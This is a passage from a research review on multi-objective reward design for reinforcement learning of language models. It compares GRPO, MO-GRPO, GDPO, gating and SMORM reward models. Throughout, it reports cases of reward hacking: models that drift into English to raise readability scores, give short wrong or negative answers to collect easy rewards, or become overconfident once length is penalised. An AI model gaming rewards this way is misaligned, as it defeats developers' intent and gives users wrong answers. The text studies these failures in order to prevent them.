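Testing whether a change to the reward has reduced the exploit requires comparing a training run with the change to one without it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) classify the outcome by the change in true reward and by any drift in features that the change didn't target. They study removing a single bias from a scalar reward, but the same test works for an added head. The exploit is reduced if the true reward is higher with the change, and has only moved if the true reward is no higher and another feature has drifted. The true reward can also rise while another feature drifts, as in the budget example, where the score for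 accuracy raised the total value but lowered candour. Lamparth and colleagues call this contaminated success.

Developers have to run this test on responses the model writes after training on the new reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no benchmark score computed from a fixed set of stored responses can distinguish a correction that worked from one that only moved the bias, even if the developers know the true reward of every response in the set.

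They demonstrated the problem by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither change occurred without the penalty. Some of the lost accuracy may result from the shorter answers, so the rise in confidence is better evidence that the exploit moved. Of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed, none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than relocated.

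The two runs must also be under equal optimisation pressure. Suppose that after 500 steps a model trained on a sum has a training reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 0.5, while a model trained on separate scores has 0.7 and 0.6. If the first model also had a true reward of 0.6 when its training reward was 0.7, the second may look safer only because the separate scores slowed its training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) guards against this by tracking the full training reward alongside the scores of a stronger judge from a different model family. Equal pressure means the same n in best-of-n selection, and in reinforcement learning developers can compare runs at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

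The independent judge can be wrong too. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in a single outside judge looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges under test. They recommend two outside measurements that work differently, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge model.

Mahmoud and colleagues changed only the verifier between runs, so their comparison is close to fair. Overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weaker verifier and 0.95 with the stronger one, and in science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The weaker verifier also gave about seven times as many credits that the reference judges unanimously rejected, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both. Better verification therefore reduced this exploit without moving it to a different type of error.

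### When a moved exploit does less harm

Defenders of separate scores can accept that some exploit will always remain but argue that it may be rarer, harder to carry out or easier to detect. It becomes rarer if a bad answer has to pass the checks of several heads at once. A bad answer that passes each of three checks 30% of the time passes all three only 2.7% of the time if the errors are independent, but still 30% of the time if the errors are identical. The aggregation rule also matters, because when the scores are summed, a bad answer can fail one check and make up the loss on another.

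Li, Woo and colleagues report a clear reduction of this kind. They rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for correct answers to mathematics problems and for brevity. When they summed the two rewards, the model solved 22.0% of test problems in at least one of four attempts. When they used a gate that gave credit for brevity only to correct answers, it solved 58.1% with the same training budget, close to the 63.4% it reached when trained on correctness alone. These figures cover only correctness and length, so an exploit that had moved to the clarity of the explanations would not show up in them.

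Sometimes adding a second reward only delays the exploit. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), image generators trained to include the requested objects left out the backgrounds. Adding a reward for human preference made the problem milder and delayed it, but shortcuts could still take over in a long enough run. In such cases the second reward helps only if the developers stop training in time.

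An exploit that is harder to carry out does less harm if honest work is then the easier way to raise the scores. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plots how often different models hack a task against the difficulty of the hack. A level of difficulty that deters one model may not deter a more capable one, so developers would have to repeat the measurement for each new model.

The exploit may become easier or harder to see, depending on where it moves. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, it moved from length to unjustified confidence, which is harder to measure. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge and tests an automated detector on the resulting hacks. But developers of a real system don't know in advance which bias to look for, and if they make the detector part of the reward, the model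 may exploit it too.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's more constructive reply is that developers should keep changing what they score. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the gain in utility per unit of resources spent on it. In the budget example, an attribute with 1 unit of effort has a sensitivity of 0.5, while one with 4 units has 0.25, so neglected attributes are the most sensitive. If developers score the most sensitive attributes, allow only a small change and then choose again, each round improves the outcome until the leading attributes are equally sensitive. If they can also hold unscored attributes fixed, they can reach the best possible state by scoring the most and the least sensitive attributes in each round.

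This procedure requires developers to know about every attribute that matters, including those they are not currently scoring, and to react before the system does much damage. It also assumes that the system lowers an unscored attribute only when doing so helps a scored one. Without that assumption, developers can guarantee nothing better than zero gain, which they get by switching the system off immediately.

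## Whether adding rewards together causes the exploit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument is about attributes that nobody scores. But an exploit can also appear when developers score everything they care about, because even accurate scores can add up to the wrong ranking, as they could for answer B. In four studies from 2025 and 2026, language models trained on several rewards at once could improve on one objective at another's expense. The studies' explanations involve different steps in the calculation, and the remedy proposed in the earliest study failed in the latest study's tests.

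### The score that varies most

Standard GRPO shifts and rescales the total reward within a group to get the advantage, so an objective influences training only as far as it influences the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, express this as the correlation between the advantage and the score $r_k$ for objective k. For very large groups it is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_k, A) = \frac{\sigma_k^2 + c_k}{\sigma_k\,\sigma}$$

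where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the score, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total, and $c_k$ is the sum of the score's covariances with the other scores. If the scores are uncorrelated, this reduces to $\sigma_k/\sigma$. Suppose one score has a standard deviation of 1 and the other a standard deviation of 5. The total then has a standard deviation of 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Training mostly follows the second score, whether or not it is the more important one. Dr. GRPO has the same bias, because omitting the division by the standard deviation doesn't change any correlation.

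A score can vary a lot because it is noisy. In a small simulation with 50 possible actions, Ichihara and colleagues made three scores by adding noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1 to the same underlying value. GRPO and Dr. GRPO improved the two less noisy scores slowly or not at all.

Their remedy, MO-GRPO, normalises each objective before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{r_{ik} - \mathrm{mean}(r_{1k},\dots,r_{Gk})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{1k},\dots,r_{Gk})}$$

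where $r_{ik}$ is response i's score on objective k. With two uncorrelated objectives, each now has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. Multiplying one score by 100 would make no difference.

The main test was translation from English into Japanese, scored separately for accuracy and readability. With GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing in English. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. With MO-GRPO, readability rose only to 0.69, but accuracy rose to 0.66. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, compared each trained model's translations with the original model's. It preferred the MO-GRPO translations 68.8% of the time and the GRPO translations 35.6% of the time.

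Two further experiments suggest that the sum was only part of the problem. When the same model translated into Chinese, GRPO raised the share of output in other languages from 14.7% to 68.7%. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty for output that wasn't in Chinese, and the share fell to 1.2% with ordinary GRPO. The judge preferred these translations to the original model's 71.5% of the time, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. Improving the readability score therefore removed most of the exploit without changing how the scores were combined. In the other experiment, which returned to Japanese, scaling the scores with a fixed mean and standard deviation measured in advance also prevented the exploit. Fixed scaling amounts to a weighted sum with well-chosen weights, so the results are evidence against adding raw scores, but not against adding scores in general.

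MO-GRPO gives every objective equal influence, which Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge is wrong if one matters more, as safety may matter more than style. The model can also learn almost nothing when objectives conflict. They trained the Llama model to follow instructions using a reward model that favours long answers and a length score that discourages them. With MO-GRPO, the reward model's score went from 5.26 to 5.28 and the length score stayed at 0.42. They consider this the right outcome for conflicting objectives.

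### What a group's total leaves out

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) arrives at nearly the same method for a different reason. Standard GRPO ignores the size of the gap between the two rewards in a group of two, so on two pass-or-fail objectives it treats totals of 0 and 1 the same as totals of 0 and 2. GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) normalises each objective within the group, adds the results with optional weights, and normalises again across the whole training batch so that updates don't grow with the number of objectives. This makes the better response's advantage twice as large when the totals are 0 and 2 as when they are 0 and 1.

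Normalising each reward separately recovers less information than Liu and colleagues claim. They describe a group of three responses in which the first two meet only the first requirement and the third meets only the second. Each response's rewards add up to 1, so GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero. They expect GDPO to produce non-zero advantages, but with equal weights it also produces zeros. The first response gets +0.71 for the requirement it met and −0.71 for the one it missed, and the values for the other two responses also cancel. Li, Woo and colleagues prove that this happens whenever every response in a group meets exactly one of two pass-or-fail requirements.

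Giving the objectives equal influence can also increase the advantage of a bad answer that the total already favours. With a plain sum, GRPO gave answer B, which is mostly wrong, an advantage of 1.18 and answer A an advantage of 0.51. Normalising each objective first changes these to 1.45 and 0.38. The four answers' harmlessness scores range only from 0.7 to 0.9, but after normalisation they count as much as the correctness scores, which range from 0.2 to 0.9. B gains because it is the most harmless answer, though only by a small margin.

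GDPO did better than GRPO in experiments. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the right format, and repeated the training five times. GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation matched GDPO's gains in correctness but never learned the format. In mathematics, with rewards for accuracy and for staying within a length limit, GRPO's correctness began to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, GDPO's accuracy was up to 6.3% higher with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.3% higher with a 4-billion-parameter one. Other developers have begun to use GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), for example, uses it to train a model that searches and reasons.

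Normalising doesn't solve the problem of one objective being much easier than the rest. Liu and colleagues found that the model often maximised the easy reward whatever the weights, and that even a large weight on the harder objective might not be enough. They recommend a gate that gives the easy reward only when the harder objective reaches a threshold, which worked better in their experiments than a larger weight.

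### A rising total and falling accuracy

The clearest record of training favouring an easy objective over a harder one comes from Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on 10,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO and an equal-weight sum of rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973, which a team watching only the total would have mistaken for rapid progress. Average accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, while the format and length rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2.

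A short, neatly formatted wrong answer earns 2 points in this scheme, while a correct answer that is too long and badly formatted earns 1. Short wrong answers are also easier to produce. Once they are common, many groups of eight contain no correct answer, so accuracy is the same for every response and has no effect on the advantages. Yuan and colleagues call this shortcut lock-in, because the model stops generating the correct answers it would need in order to recover.

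Their remedy is to change the weights during training. For each objective, the algorithm keeps a moving average $\mu_k$ of the score, its standard deviation $\sigma_k$, and the latest change in the average, $\Delta_k$. With $\bar\mu$ for the mean of the averages, and with the default settings, it computes

$$S_k = \ln\!\big(1+e^{5(\bar\mu-\mu_k)}\big), \qquad V_k = 1+\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad P_k = \ln\!\big(1+e^{-5\Delta_k}\big)$$

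The factor $S_k$ is large if the objective lags behind the others, $V_k$ is large if its score is unstable, and $P_k$ is large if the score is falling. The weight is proportional to their product, rescaled so that the K weights average 1:

$$w_k = K\,\frac{S_kV_kP_k}{\sum_j S_jV_jP_j}$$

At step 40 of the equal-weight run, accuracy averaged 0.09, while the format and length scores averaged about 0.94. The shortfall factor alone would give accuracy a weight of 2.6 and the other two 0.2 each. A correct answer that failed on format and length would then earn 2.6 points, compared with 0.4 for a short, well-formatted wrong answer.

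The table below shows Qwen3-4B's scores out of 100, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. The last column is the mean of the other three columns.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| GRPO, double weight on accuracy | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |
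| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 74.9 |
| PPO, equal weights | 54.3 | 53.5 | 55.8 | 54.5 |

Training with equal-weight GRPO lowered the model's accuracy by 18 points. Training with adaptive weights raised it by 5 points, but format and length compliance were about 25 points lower than with equal weights. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need long reasoning, so the model often reached the 3,000-token limit before closing the required format tags.

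The adaptive run has a lower mean score than the equal-weight run, 66.8 against 75.4, and the equal-weight run was trained to maximise that mean. Anyone who still prefers the adaptive run values accuracy more than equal weights imply. The choice of weights can't be the whole explanation, though defenders of scalar rewards would blame it. Doubling the weight on accuracy produced a model that scored higher on all three objectives, so the equal-weight run had not found the model with the highest mean.

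The choice of algorithm matters too. GDPO reached almost the same mean as GRPO with equal weights but kept 15 more points of accuracy. PPO also avoided the collapse, but it made much less progress on format and length, so it may not have optimised the sum hard enough to cause it.

Adding rewards together doesn't always fail. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on fixed-weight sums of accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Accuracy was between 0.832 and 0.837 under three sets of weights, and between 0.825 and 0.850 when they adjusted the reward during training. These figures are averages over each run's non-dominated checkpoints, so they might not show a collapse late in a run. In Yuan and colleagues' own experiments, the equal-weight sum raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter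 DeepSeek model from 8.5 to 15.9, compared with 18.6 for adaptive weights. When the objectives were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together, adaptive weights improved Qwen3-4B's overall score only from 78.9 to 79.5.

Adaptive weighting also can't separate a difficult objective from a faulty scorer. If a scorer gives low marks to good answers, its objective will appear to lag, and the algorithm will increase that objective's weight. Yuan and colleagues warn that their method doesn't check whether the rewards are valid.

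### A model with two objectives

Li, Woo and colleagues give the most general argument that the sum itself is at fault. They reduce training to a single prompt, two pass-or-fail objectives and three kinds of behaviour. If the primary objective is correctness and the secondary one is brevity, the possible results are:

| Behaviour | Correct and brief | Correct only | Brief only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
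| Aims for neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Aims for brevity | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Aims for correctness | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

The compatibility η is the probability that a response meets both objectives at once. The success rate ρ is the probability that a response aimed at correctness succeeds when it doesn't meet both. Importantly, brevity is the only one of the two objectives that a model can always meet.

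An aggregation rule is symmetric if exchanging the two scores leaves the result unchanged. Li, Woo and colleagues consider symmetric rules that never fall when a score rises, and that give more reward for meeting one objective than for meeting neither. Write $f(1,0)$ for the reward when a response is correct but not brief, and so on. Aiming for brevity then earns more on average than aiming for correctness, by

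$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big(f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big)$$

With η at 0.1, ρ at 0.9 and a plain sum, brevity earns 1.10 and correctness 1.01. The theorem states that if GRPO's updates always equal their average value, the probability of aiming for brevity approaches 1 for any η and ρ below 1, no matter how likely the model was to aim for correctness at the start. The proof also covers Dr. GRPO. The theorem would not cover a comparison by dominance, because dominance would not rank a response that is only correct against one that is only brief.

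The result is less surprising than it sounds, since training on a reward should favour the behaviour that earns the most of it. But the theorem also shows how small an asymmetry is enough. Even if the model gets 99% of its attempts right, brevity still eventually dominates, though this may take a long time. In one calculation by Li, Woo and colleagues, the probability of brevity took a million updates to reach 0.99.

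The outcome is also not always an exploit. If the developers value correctness at $w_P$ and brevity at $w_A$, with $w_P$ the larger, aiming for brevity lowers the true reward only if $\rho\,w_P > w_A$. Suppose correctness is worth 1, brevity is worth 0.5 and attempts at correctness succeed 40% of the time. Attempting correctness then earns 0.4 on average, compared with 0.5 for brevity, so the brief response favored by the summed reward is the better choice.

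### The sum, the minimum and small weights

To test the theorem, Li, Woo and colleagues trained models with GRPO for 500 steps on correctness and one synthetic secondary reward. Each mathematics run used one of two secondary rewards. The first gave 1 for a response under 200 tokens, and the second gave 1 for a negative final answer. The second represents a flaw in a scorer, since nobody wants negative answers for their own sake. The results below are for Qwen3-4B, and Pass@4 is the share of held-out problems that the model solved in at least one of four attempts.

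| Reward | Pass@4 with brevity | Average tokens | Pass@4 with negative answers | Share of answers negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 100% |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 secondary | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 76.1% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 | 100% |
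| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 4.1% |

When the correctness and brevity rewards were added with equal weight, the model stopped reasoning and wrote only a boxed guess. Similarly, when the secondary reward in programming was for speed, the model wrote fast programs that gave wrong answers, and pass@4 fell from 0.593 with correctness alone to 0.350 with the sum.

The failure with the small weight is more revealing because the weighted total ranked the models correctly. On the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, training with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produced a model that gave a negative answer almost every time and was right 2.7% of the time. Its average weighted reward was about 0.12. The model trained on correctness alone would have earned 0.28 under the same weights, so the algorithm ended far below an achievable reward.

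GRPO's normalisation can cancel a small weight, as the example of a reward for using the right language showed. If none of the eight responses in a group is correct and one has a negative answer, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct answer would get if the other seven responses earned nothing. On hard problems, the small weight therefore has no effect. Li, Woo and colleagues tried weights on the secondary reward from 0.1 to 0.5 with the smaller model, and lower weights only delayed the collapse. In their two-objective model, Dr. GRPO favours correctness whenever the ratio of the secondary weight to the primary weight is below ρ. Using Dr. GRPO with a small secondary weight might therefore prevent the collapse, but they trained language models with Dr. GRPO only on equal weights, and those runs also collapsed.

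The theorem doesn't apply to the minimum rule, because the rule gives no reward for meeting only one objective. The rule failed instead because, with the brevity reward, a long correct solution gets no reward, so training doesn't reinforce the reasoning that might later become short correct solutions. The model learned to guess, which was right about 20% of the time. The gate produced answers that were both correct and short 33% of the time, so it did better than the minimum rule even on the outcome that the minimum rule rewards.

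Another rule started the brevity weight at 0.5 and lowered it during training whenever more than half of the responses were brief. The weight reached zero within about 20 steps of the shortcut taking over. The model then trained on correctness alone for the rest of the run, but its final pass@4 was still only 0.222. This is good evidence for the lock-in that Yuan and colleagues describe, and it suggests that adaptive weights have to act before the shortcut takes over.

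Results varied more in larger models and another model family. Adding the negative-answer reward to the correctness reward reduced the accuracy of Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters from over 76% to about 6%. With the brevity reward instead, the smaller Llama's accuracy collapsed, but the larger one still solved more than half of the problems by reasoning briefly. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the sum of correctness and brevity was unstable and finished at 57.9% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for correctness alone. When trained with the negative-answer reward instead, Qwen kept pace with the correctness-only model for most of the run and then fell to 4.4%, so a shorter experiment would have missed the failure.

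### Why normalising worked in one study and failed in another

MO-GRPO prevented the exploit in translation but did no better than a plain sum in Li, Woo and colleagues' later experiments. In translation, readability varied more than accuracy, so normalising reduced readability's influence. The models could also already translate, and almost every response gave the algorithm some information about accuracy. In the later study, correctness and brevity were both scored 0 or 1, so there was little difference in scale to correct, but the model could earn one reward more easily than the other.

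Normalising can make that difference worse. If only one of eight responses is brief, its normalised brevity score is +2.65, the same as the correctness score when only one response is correct, even if brevity takes no skill. When some responses in a group meet neither objective, MO-GRPO makes both kinds of success more likely, and the one the model can repeat more reliably soon becomes more common.

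The two-objective model shows that compatibility also matters. The theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, whose advantage depends on more than the combined reward, so Li, Woo and colleagues calculated its behaviour numerically. With groups of eight and ρ at 0.9, MO-GRPO always moves towards brevity if η is below about 0.18. Above that, it can stay with either behaviour, depending on where it starts. A model that can already satisfy both objectives fairly often may therefore be safe with MO-GRPO when a weaker one isn't. This fits the translation results, though nobody has measured η for translation.

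Some of the difference may come from the secondary rewards themselves. Li, Woo and colleagues designed theirs to be easy, and their brevity reward gives a nine-token guess as much credit as a careful 190-token solution. Ichihara and colleagues' length score falls when an answer is much shorter than the reference, so a bare guess would usually score low. The 512-token response limit may also have contributed. Before training, Qwen3-4B's responses averaged 497 tokens, so many were probably cut off before reaching an answer, which would have made correctness look harder than it was. The Llama runs had twice the limit and started at about 50% accuracy or more, but training on the sum still collapsed with the negative-answer reward, so the limit can't explain every failure.

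These experiments show that adding a legitimate reward can ruin a model when that reward is much easier to earn than the reward for correctness. They don't show how often this happens with the rewards companies use.

### Putting one objective first

Li, Woo and colleagues' own method, Trust-Anchored Gating, multiplies the primary score by a factor that grows with the secondary scores. If $r_P$ is the primary score and $\lambda_k$ is the weight on secondary objective k, the reward is

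$$f = r_P\,\frac{1+\sum_k \lambda_k r_k}{1+\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

With pass-or-fail scores, a wrong answer earns nothing even if it is brief, and a correct answer earns more if it is brief. In the two-objective model, GRPO then moves towards correctness from any starting point and for any positive weight, as long as ρ is above 0 and η is below 1.

With correctness as the primary objective and both weights at 1, the four invented answers receive these rewards, and GRPO would turn them into the advantages on the right:

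| Answer | Correctness | Gate reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.63 | +1.15 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.51 | +0.37 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.46 | +0.08 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.19 | −1.60 |

B now comes last, and training would make it less likely. But C ranks above D because it is more correct, even though A dominates C and nothing dominates D. Graded scores also weaken the guarantee. A fully correct answer that scored 0 on harmlessness and brevity would receive a reward of 0.33, while an answer that scored 0.34 on correctness and 1 on the others would receive 0.34. A team that used graded correctness would need a threshold, like the one Liu and colleagues recommend, to stop high scores on the other objectives from making up for low correctness.

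The gate also had drawbacks in the experiments. Combined with the brevity reward, it shortened Qwen3-4B's answers by 44% compared with training on correctness alone, but it also lowered pass@4 by 5 points. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 39% of all responses were short and wrong, compared with about 7% after training on correctness alone. Those answers received no reward, so the model had apparently learned to be brief on problems it could solve and then did the same on problems it couldn't. On the two Llama models, accuracy with the gate and the brevity reward was 65.7% and 62.7%, compared with 76.6% for correctness alone.

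Like maximin, the gate produces one number per response but needs the separate scores to calculate it. Developers also have to know which objective to put first.

Li, Woo and colleagues propose a test for developers who don't know which objective should be primary. They train a separate copy of the model on each objective for 300 steps and measure how far each copy drifts from the original, using the KL divergence per generated token. The objective that causes the least drift becomes the primary one. They reason that learning a shortcut, such as answering every problem with the same negative number, should cause more drift because the original model almost never did it. The test picked correctness in all eight comparisons, and the secondary objective caused between 2.8 and 23 times as much drift. The test has to use responses from the newly trained copies. With the original model's responses,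 it would have picked brevity for Qwen3-4B.

Low drift shows that an objective rewards something the model already does, which doesn't make the objective trustworthy. A score for polite phrasing might cause little drift in a model that is already polite, and the test could then rank politeness above correctness. Li, Woo and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward. They also assume that at least one objective has no easy shortcut. In their experiments that objective was correctness, which they checked against known answers or with program tests. If the checker accepts a wrong answer, the gate gives that answer the full secondary reward.

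They leave open what to do when several objectives deserve priority, or none does. For example, a company may be unwilling to rank correctness above safety. In open-ended conversation, there may be no reliable checker for either, so any objective the developers put first would depend on a learned score that the model could exploit.

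## Whether separate outputs fail separately

When no reliable checker can supply a gate's primary score, developers can only hope that the other scores reveal bad answers that the primary score misses. This works only if the scores miss different bad answers. Heads on a shared network may well miss the same ones, because they use the same internal representation and often learn from overlapping labels, such as HelpSteer2's closely correlated ratings for correctness and helpfulness.

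### A head that training discards

Reinforcement learning on human preferences often makes a language model's answers longer without making them better. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in an early design called *ODIN*, tried to prevent this by putting two heads on one reward model and training both on the same human comparisons. The loss pushed the part of the preference that depended on length into one head and the part that reflected quality into the other. They then used only the quality head during reinforcement learning. ArmoRM's verbosity correction has a similar purpose, but it adjusts finished scores, whereas ODIN changes what the reward model learns.

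The language model still receives a single number as its reward. The extra head filters out a bias that developers have to identify in advance.

A later test suggests that filtering out length isn't enough. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter version of ODIN and used it as the reward for PPO, with prompts from a dataset that the reward model hadn't been trained on. A larger reward model, not used in the training, scored the responses, and its scores fell during the run. This shows that the quality head was exploitable, but not that the exploit had moved from length to something else, because they didn't report which features of the responses had changed. They also ran PPO without a KL penalty, so the policy was freer to drift than in most training runs.

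### Training on ratings, deciding on one number

Zhang and colleagues propose a different use for extra heads. Their reward model, SMORM, has a scalar head that learns from comparisons and a vector head that learns from ratings on several objectives. If $h$ is the shared network's internal representation of a prompt and response, $w$ the scalar head and $W$ the vector head, training minimises the average of

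$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(w^{\top}h(x,y_c) - w^{\top}h(x,y_r)\big) + \big\| W^{\top}h(x',y') - \mathbf{r} \big\|^2$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second is the squared error on the ratings $\mathbf{r}$ of a response $y'$ to prompt $x'$. The two terms can use different prompts and responses, but both train the shared network. Developers can then use the scalar head alone, the average of the vector head's scores, or the average of both heads.

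In the main experiment, the comparisons came from Skywork80K and the ratings from HelpSteer2. The researchers kept only the rated responses that also appeared in the comparison data, so the ratings used to train the vector head added new labels but no new text. The reward models and the language model trained with them were all 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. The prompts came from a third dataset, Unified-Feedback, with 20,000 for PPO and another 1,000 for testing. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback acted as the judge.

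For best-of-n selection, the researchers raised n from 1 to 405. They measured the resulting distance from the original model as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which gives about 5 at n = 405. The comparison included GRM, a scalar reward model that its developers also train to generate text, as a way of keeping its representation general. The judge's scores changed as follows:

| Reward | During PPO | As n increased |
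|---|---|---|
| ODIN, quality head | Fell | Rose modestly |
| GRM | Rose | Fell |
| Scalar and vector models trained separately, then combined | Rose steadily | Rose steadily, but did worse than a plain scalar model |
| SMORM, scalar head | Rose more than any of the above | Rose more than any of the above |
| SMORM, both heads | About the same as the scalar head | About the same as the scalar head |

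The similarity of the last two rows matters most for the debate about reward vectors. SMORM performed almost as well when its vector head was ignored after training, so the improvement probably came from what the shared network had learned, not from using several scores for each decision. The version that used both heads also averaged their outputs into one number. The experiment didn't test the vector head alone as a reward, or any method that compares responses by dominance.

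The separately trained pair was the more direct test of whether a vector can catch a scalar's mistakes, since the two models shared no trained parameters. The combination beat ODIN and GRM in both settings, but under best-of-n selection the plain scalar model did better without the vector model's help. Zhang and colleagues blame the vector model's poor accuracy. The following RewardBench scores, from models trained on 40,000 comparisons and the HelpSteer2 ratings, show how far it lagged and how much joint training helped:

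| Reward model | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, scalar head | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| 2 billion parameters, vector head | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| 7 billion parameters, scalar head | 68.5 | 77.8 |
| 7 billion parameters, vector head | 66.0 | 79.9 |

The small vector model was barely useful alone, since guessing would score about 50. A scorer that weak can catch some of a better scorer's errors, but it also overrules many correct judgements. The 7-billion-parameter vector head ended slightly ahead of its scalar partner, so vector heads are not inherently less accurate. A shortage of good ratings limits their accuracy, because ratings cost far more to collect than comparisons.

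### What the ratings add

Zhang and colleagues scored the PPO-trained models' responses on the five HelpSteer2 objectives. Training against the plain scalar model raised scores for complexity and verbosity but lowered them for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Training against SMORM's scalar head raised all five scores.

These scores came from SMORM's own vector head, so they are a fair check on the plain scalar model, which is a separate network, but a weaker check on SMORM. If the shared representation had a flaw, PPO could exploit it to raise the scalar reward and all five scores at once. The outside judge's scores also rose, which makes this less likely. In a further test on 500 prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, the SMORM-trained model beat the model trained with a plain scalar reward 75.7% of the time and lost 23.8% of the time. The comparison data for the reward models came from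 the same source as these prompts, so this test was easier than the one with unfamiliar prompts.

The paper offers two theoretical explanations. One theorem concerns a response's average score on the vector head, $r_m$, and its score on the scalar head, $r_s$. Under assumptions that include a positive overall correlation between the ratings and people's choices, it gives

$$r_m \ge c\,r_s - \varepsilon$$

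for some constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$. A high enough scalar score therefore guarantees a respectable average rating, which would explain why the vector head adds little once training is over. But the guarantee is only as good as $\varepsilon$ is small, and Zhang and colleagues don't estimate it. It also covers only the average. Suppose $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.5 and a response has a scalar score of 3. Its average rating must be at least 1, which is consistent with 0 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 2.5 each for complexity and verbosity.

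Another theorem explains why joint training makes the scalar head more accurate. Both sets of labels carry information about the shared network's parameters, so training on both reduces random error in the parameter estimates. The proof assumes that the model has enough capacity and training for systematic error to be negligible. Reward hacking often exploits systematic errors, such as a consistent preference for long answers, so the theorem explains the higher benchmark scores better than it explains the resistance to hacking.

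This argument would hold even if the extra labels weren't about different objectives, because a second head trained on a single overall rating would also add information. Zhang and colleagues don't report a control for this, so their results can't separate the value of several objectives from the value of more detailed labels. A developer could easily run one by training the second head only on HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings.

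### How an extra score can do harm

The same paper shows how separate scores can make a reward model worse. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, includes pairs of responses written in the same style, one of which contains an error. A good model should give both responses the same scores for complexity and verbosity and score the correct one higher on the other objectives. Zhang and colleagues trained a vector model on HelpSteer2 alone and measured the gap between its scores for the correct and incorrect responses. The gap in complexity should have been zero, but its standard deviation was 1.14. The correct response led by an average of only 0.08 on helpfulness, where it should have been clearly ahead.

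When such scores are added together, random variation on an irrelevant objective can easily outweigh a real difference in quality. Joint training reduced the standard deviation for complexity to 0.33 and raised the average lead on helpfulness to 0.43. The noise before joint training would also have stopped many correct answers from dominating wrong ones.

Larger reward models may need less protection against hacking. When the researchers repeated the test on unfamiliar prompts with 7-billion-parameter reward models, the plain scalar model showed no clear sign of hacking. SMORM still did better than GRM, by a wider margin than on familiar prompts. But the judge may not have been independent, because it was a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, which was also the base for these reward models. If the judge and a reward model had inherited the same flaws, exploiting them would have raised both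 scores and looked like progress.

### Several models of the same judgement

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all predict the same thing, usually overall quality, and whose scores developers average or otherwise combine. If two members disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so developers can treat disagreement as a warning and, for example, use the lowest score as the reward. The heads of a reward vector score different things, such as correctness and brevity, so a gap between their scores may reflect a real trade-off rather than an error.

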